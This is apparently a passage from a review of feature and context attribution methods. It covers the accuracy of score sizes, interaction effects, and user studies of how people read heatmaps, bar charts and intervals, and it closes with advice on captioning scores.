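The ContextCite paper also tests whether the weights are the right size. It compares predicted and actual log-odds for new selections of sentences and reports the root mean squared error, which was lower for LASSO than for ordinary regression when there were few runs. Doubling every weight would give a poor result on this test. However, the error is measured for whole selections, so mistakes in individual weights may cancel out. Someone who wants to tell users that a particular sentence raised the log-odds by 2 should compare individual weights with the effects of removing those sentences one at a time.

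Measuring those one-at-a-time effects usually takes a separate run for each part of the prompt. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) propose a way to estimate all of them with fewer runs. They give each part a weight between 0 (fully visible to the model) and 1 (fully masked) and use the Taylor expansion around the complete prompt. As in attribution patching, the gradient gives the linear term for every part. They estimate the higher-order terms by moving the weights of all parts in random directions, measuring how the gradient changes, and averaging the results. For the parts whose estimates are most uncertain, they measure the effect directly.

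The number of runs needed to keep the error in every effect to at most about ε, with high probability, grows in proportion to √(log(1/ε)) / ε. It doesn't grow with the length of the prompt, so the savings should be greatest for very long prompts. Bounding the error in every effect is a stronger guarantee than calibration, which only requires scores to be right on average. But the proof assumes that the higher-order terms shrink quickly, a property called stability.

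Liaw and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-1B with one prompt of 12 passages, after separately handling the passage that contained the answer. The terms shrank over the first four orders, which is consistent with stability but doesn't prove it. They call the experiment a proof of concept and note that measuring all 12 effects directly might have been faster. The method still needs a test on a prompt long enough for it to save time.

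### Changing several parts at once

Even exact scores for single components don't generally add up to the effect of changing several together. For components i and j, the Taylor expansion gives

effect of patching both ≈ Δᵢ + Δⱼ + δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ

where Hᵢⱼ describes how changing one component alters the slope for the other. For b and c in the toy model, the last term is +0.30, which makes up the difference between the sum of their separate effects (−0.60) and their joint effect (−0.30).

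Neither of the corrections for attribution patching accounts for these interactions. Zhang and Wang correct the effect of each component separately and mention that patching several together adds interaction terms. Zhang and colleagues warn that a low error for individual effects doesn't make a circuit faithful when someone intervenes on all of it at once. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, which form 523,776 pairs, so measuring every interaction would take far longer than measuring every head. But someone who has already chosen a set of heads can measure their joint effect directly by patching them all in a single run.

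## How people read the size of a score

A score can equal its reference effect and still mislead readers, because they often have to judge how much a feature mattered from a shade of red or the length of a bar, without seeing the number.

### Rating the importance of coloured words

*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested how accurately people read the size of a score. Each of 50 crowdworkers saw 150 sentences from English online reviews, in which a deeper red behind a word meant a higher score. They rated from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence had been to a model that judged the review's sentiment.

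The scores were random, so long words were no more likely to have high scores than short ones. If people still rated long words as more important, the reason had to be how they read the display. To separate such influences, Schuff and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 7,442 ratings. It assumes that each rating reflects a hidden, continuous level of perceived importance:

perceived importance = g₁(score) + g₂(word length) + g₃(sentence length) + … + participant effect + sentence effect

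Each g is a smooth curve fitted to the data, and fitted thresholds divide the hidden scale into the seven ratings. The participant effect allows for people who rate everything high or low. If people responded only to the colour, every curve except g₁ would be flat.

The score had by far the largest influence, but several other factors changed the rating of a word with a given score:

- **Word length.** Ratings rose with length up to about eight characters and then fell. A longer word has a larger coloured area, which may explain the rise.
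- **Sentence length.** Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- **Repeated exposure.** Ratings rose over the 150 sentences, perhaps because people held back at first to leave room for stronger colours.
- **Other scores in the sentence.** A word got a lower rating when more of the other words had a deeper colour. One participant explained a rating of 3 by saying that the word seemed to be "the third darkest".
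- **The reader's own opinion.** Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning got higher ratings. Another participant gave a red full stop only a 3, unsure why punctuation would matter.

Heatmaps can be hard to compare because readers may judge each colour against the colours around it, even if the software uses the same colour scale for every input.

These ratings show only that people can read the same score differently. They can't show whether people see a doubled score as a doubled effect, because a rating of 6 doesn't mean twice as much as a rating of 3.

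### Neighbouring words and replications

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, then in English with scores from integrated gradients. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) used Wikipedia sentences, with random scores for 64 participants and SHAP scores for another 36. The table shows which factors had a statistically significant effect in four of these experiments.

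| Factor | English reviews, random scores | German, random scores | English reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Repeated exposure | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rank of the score in its sentence | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Only word length had an effect every time. The effects of the other factors seem to depend on the language, the task or the scores, so a correction developed for one display may not suit another.

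Jacovi and colleagues also asked whether the score of "New" changes how people read the score of "York". With random scores, a word with a middling score was rated higher when the word to its left in a common phrase had a higher score. A higher score on an unrelated neighbour lowered the rating. With SHAP scores, the effect within phrases came from the right-hand neighbour, and its direction depended on the rated word's own score. Neighbouring scores do affect ratings, but these results are too inconsistent to predict the size of the effect.

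The SHAP experiment also shows how a display can hide the actual size of scores. The largest SHAP score was 0.405, so Jacovi and colleagues divided every score by 0.405 to use the full range of colour. This kept the ratios between scores, but a reader who took full red to mean an effect of 1 would overestimate the effect by a factor of about 2.5.

### Two corrections to the display

In the experiment with integrated gradients, Schuff and colleagues tried two ways of reducing these distortions. Each of the 60 participants saw 50 sentences with the ordinary heatmap, 50 with corrected colours and 50 with a bar chart above the words.

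The colour correction uses the statistical model from the first experiment to predict how important each word will look, given its score, length and other properties. It compares this prediction with one for a reference case, then makes the colour paler for words that people are likely to overrate and deeper for words they are likely to underrate. It repeats this in small steps across the whole sentence, because changing one colour alters how the others look.

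In the bar chart, every word has a bar of the same width, so a long word gets no more coloured area than a short one with the same score. The scale runs from 0 at the bottom of the chart to 1 at the top.

The bars removed the effect of word length almost completely. The corrected colours replaced it with a different distortion that was about as strong. Schuff and colleagues report that the correction removed the effect of repeated exposure, since the fitted curve became almost flat. But that effect wasn't statistically significant in this experiment even with the ordinary heatmap, so the evidence for the correction is weak. Most of the other distortions remained under both displays, including the effect of a score's rank, which Schuff and colleagues had expected the bars to reduce.

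Bars are better than colours when readers need to recover a word's score. The colour correction can give two words with the same score different colours, so a legend that converts colours to scores would be wrong for at least one of them.

For images, *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) found that the type of display and the range of scores it includes affect how people perceive a heatmap.

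### Whether more faithful heatmaps help people

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, asked whether heatmaps help people learn how an image classifier works. They collected data from 1,150 participants, and about 240 passed the screening in each of three experiments. Participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions, most of them with heatmaps as well, and then predicted its output for seven new images without heatmaps. They did this three times. The measure of usefulness, called utility, is

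utility = accuracy after training with heatmaps / accuracy after training without them

combined over the three rounds.

In the first experiment, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. In the last round, people who had seen Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted its output correctly 84 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for those who had seen none. In the second experiment, which used leaves from two plant families, three of the six attribution methods significantly helped people predict the output. None helped in the third experiment, where the classifier often confused two species of fox.

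Colin and colleagues then compared utility with results on the deletion test. The relationship was weak and possibly negative, and some of the least useful methods were among the best on deletion. The similarity of the highlighted regions in the two classes predicted utility better. If heatmaps highlight the ears of both foxes, they show that the classifier uses the ears but not which feature of the ears it uses.

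Deletion tests the ranking of scores, and the study didn't include measures that use their size, such as Deletion Correlation and Magnitude Aligned Scoring. The experiments that introduced those two measures compared scores with model outputs, not with readers' judgements, so a good result on either isn't evidence that people will understand a heatmap better.

The study also does not show that the size of scores is unimportant to readers. To discover that a classifier relies on snow, people only need to know which region matters most. To test whether readers use size, researchers would have to ask participants for an amount, such as how far the output will drop when someone masks a region. They could then plot these predictions against the measured drops and report a slope and intercept, as they would for the scores themselves.

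Another drawback of comparing attribution methods is that their heatmaps differ in sharpness and complexity. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using artificial heatmaps that looked alike but varied in accuracy. Its 200 participants saw a jagged curve and predicted whether a simulated AI would assign it to class A or B. The answer depended on a peak or valley hidden among similar ones, and the heatmap overlapped the true position of that peak or valley by a fixed percentage.

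| Overlap with the true position | Correct predictions | Participants who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. The difference between the first two rows is inconclusive, but accuracy was clearly lower at 70 percent overlap than at 85 or 100. Faithful heatmaps can therefore help people, though even perfect ones helped only some participants. The experiment varied where the highlighted region was, not the size of the scores, and its legend ran from low to high importance without numbers.

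### Adding up bars

Readers of bar charts use the lengths of the bars. In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) interviewed 20 students as they predicted an AI's decisions from tables with five attributes, such as the chemical properties of a wine. When the bars showed both the direction and size of each score, all the students roughly added up the bars for each label and chose the label with the larger total. When the bars showed only size, students used several strategies, and some looked for patterns in the scores while ignoring the attributes' values.

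A larger study with 335 online participants supported this. Rawshan and colleagues fitted models of each strategy to people's answers. With size-only bars, adding up fit best in 37 to 39 percent of sessions, and a strategy that ignored the scores fit best in 22 to 35 percent.

Adding up bars works only if the scores satisfy completeness. In the toy model f = 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.3bc, the Shapley values satisfy it, but the drops in output from masking each feature alone don't.

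Readers also need the baseline output to get from the total of the scores to the model's output, but many find it unhelpful. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, compared six displays for a model that recommended loans. They asked participants which parts had helped them understand the model, and 16 named the baseline output among the most useful while 52 named it among the least useful.

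In a follow-up experiment, Kaufman and colleagues added the model's output and the direction and size of each feature's effect to plots from which people had previously had to infer the effects. Comprehension improved by 0.68 standard deviations, a moderately large gain, but the experiment can't show which addition was responsible. It also tested only whether people could identify the model's decision, the most important feature and the direction of each effect, not whether they understood the amounts.

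People are poor judges of their own understanding. In the comparison of six displays, the correlation between perceived and actual comprehension was only 0.33. This is a reason for caution about the self-reported results in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), where 128 participants said they understood charts better and trusted them more when a language model had added a written explanation.

### Percentages and intervals

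No published study appears to have tested directly whether people read attribution scores as probabilities or percentages. If the toy model's output is the probability of "dog", a display might show feature a's score of 0.40 as "40%". The score means that feature a accounts for 40 percentage points of the rise from 0.1 to 0.8, which is 57 percent of the rise and half of the final output. A reader could mistake the 40% for a share of the rise or of the output, or for a probability.

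There is some evidence that even specialists find displays of feature attributions and effects unclear. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under European data protection law, experts found the format of SHAP plots confusing, and two thought the explanations might be misleading. *FINCH* (2025) tested a display of feature effects on people with machine-learning experience. Participants were initially unsure what "uncertainty" meant, and one thought it referred to the model's prediction.

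Showing an interval beside each score doesn't necessarily help. In *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021), people accepted or rejected wines using a model's quality estimate and a score for each chemical property. Some displays also gave a margin of error for each score, based on a 90 percent interval. Among the 131 participants analysed, those who saw the margins took about 18 seconds per wine instead of 15. Their decisions and their trust in the system were not significantly better than with plain scores.

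Interviews with 12 other people suggest why. One believed a property was good for the wine, and when its score was −0.1 with a margin of 1.0, she used the margin to justify treating the score as positive. Another became less certain of the wine's overall quality after seeing the margins, although they only divided up an uncertainty already shown on the screen.

Wang and colleagues also tried shrinking the scores of uncertain measurements and shifting the credit to other properties. This increased the number of correct decisions from 12.6 to 13.9 out of 15. But changing the scores this way could miscalibrate those that were previously the right size.

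The intervals in this study described errors in measuring the wine, whereas the credible intervals of BayesLIME describe the effect of drawing too few samples, and people might respond to those differently. Drawing intervals on bars also has a known problem. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) describes research in which people judged values inside a bar more likely than values equally far beyond its end. For a bar that ends at 15, they would tend to think 13 more likely than 17. A dot with a line through it would avoid shading one side of the interval more than the other.

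### What to state beside a score

A display of scores should show the reference effect, the units, the baseline, the error, and whether anyone has tested more than the scores' ranking. The table does this for two sets of scores from the toy model, treating the model's output as the probability of "dog". The Shapley values are estimates from 100 random feature orders, so the scores for b and c differ slightly by chance.

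| | Estimated Shapley values | Drops from masking alone |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for a, b and c | 40, 16, 14 | 40, 30, 30 |
| Reference effect | Average rise when the feature is added, over all orders | Drop when only that feature is removed |
| Units | Percentage points | Percentage points |
| Baseline | All three features absent, probability 10% | That feature absent, the other two present |
| Error | None for a, about ±3 for b and c from sampling | None |
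| Can readers add the scores? | Yes, they total the rise of 70 | No, they total 100 |
| What has been tested | Only the order, with a deletion test | The amounts, by direct measurement |

Most readers would find a sentence or two clearer than the table. A caption for the second set of scores could read: "The model gives this image an 80 percent probability of 'dog'. Removing a lowers it to 40 percent, and removing either b or c lowers it to 50 percent. These drops overlap, so they can't be added up."

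The first set needs more care because a reader may think 16 is the drop from removing b, when the actual drop is 30. If the developer has tested only the order of the scores, the safest display is a ranking without numbers or bars. It would list a first, then b and c together, because the gap between b and c is within the sampling error. If the developer has also tested size, the caption can give the result, such as "in similar images, removing a feature with a score of 30 lowers the probability by 14 points on average".

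These suggested captions would need testing on readers. A test could ask people to predict the output after removing b, and count how many answer 50 percent.
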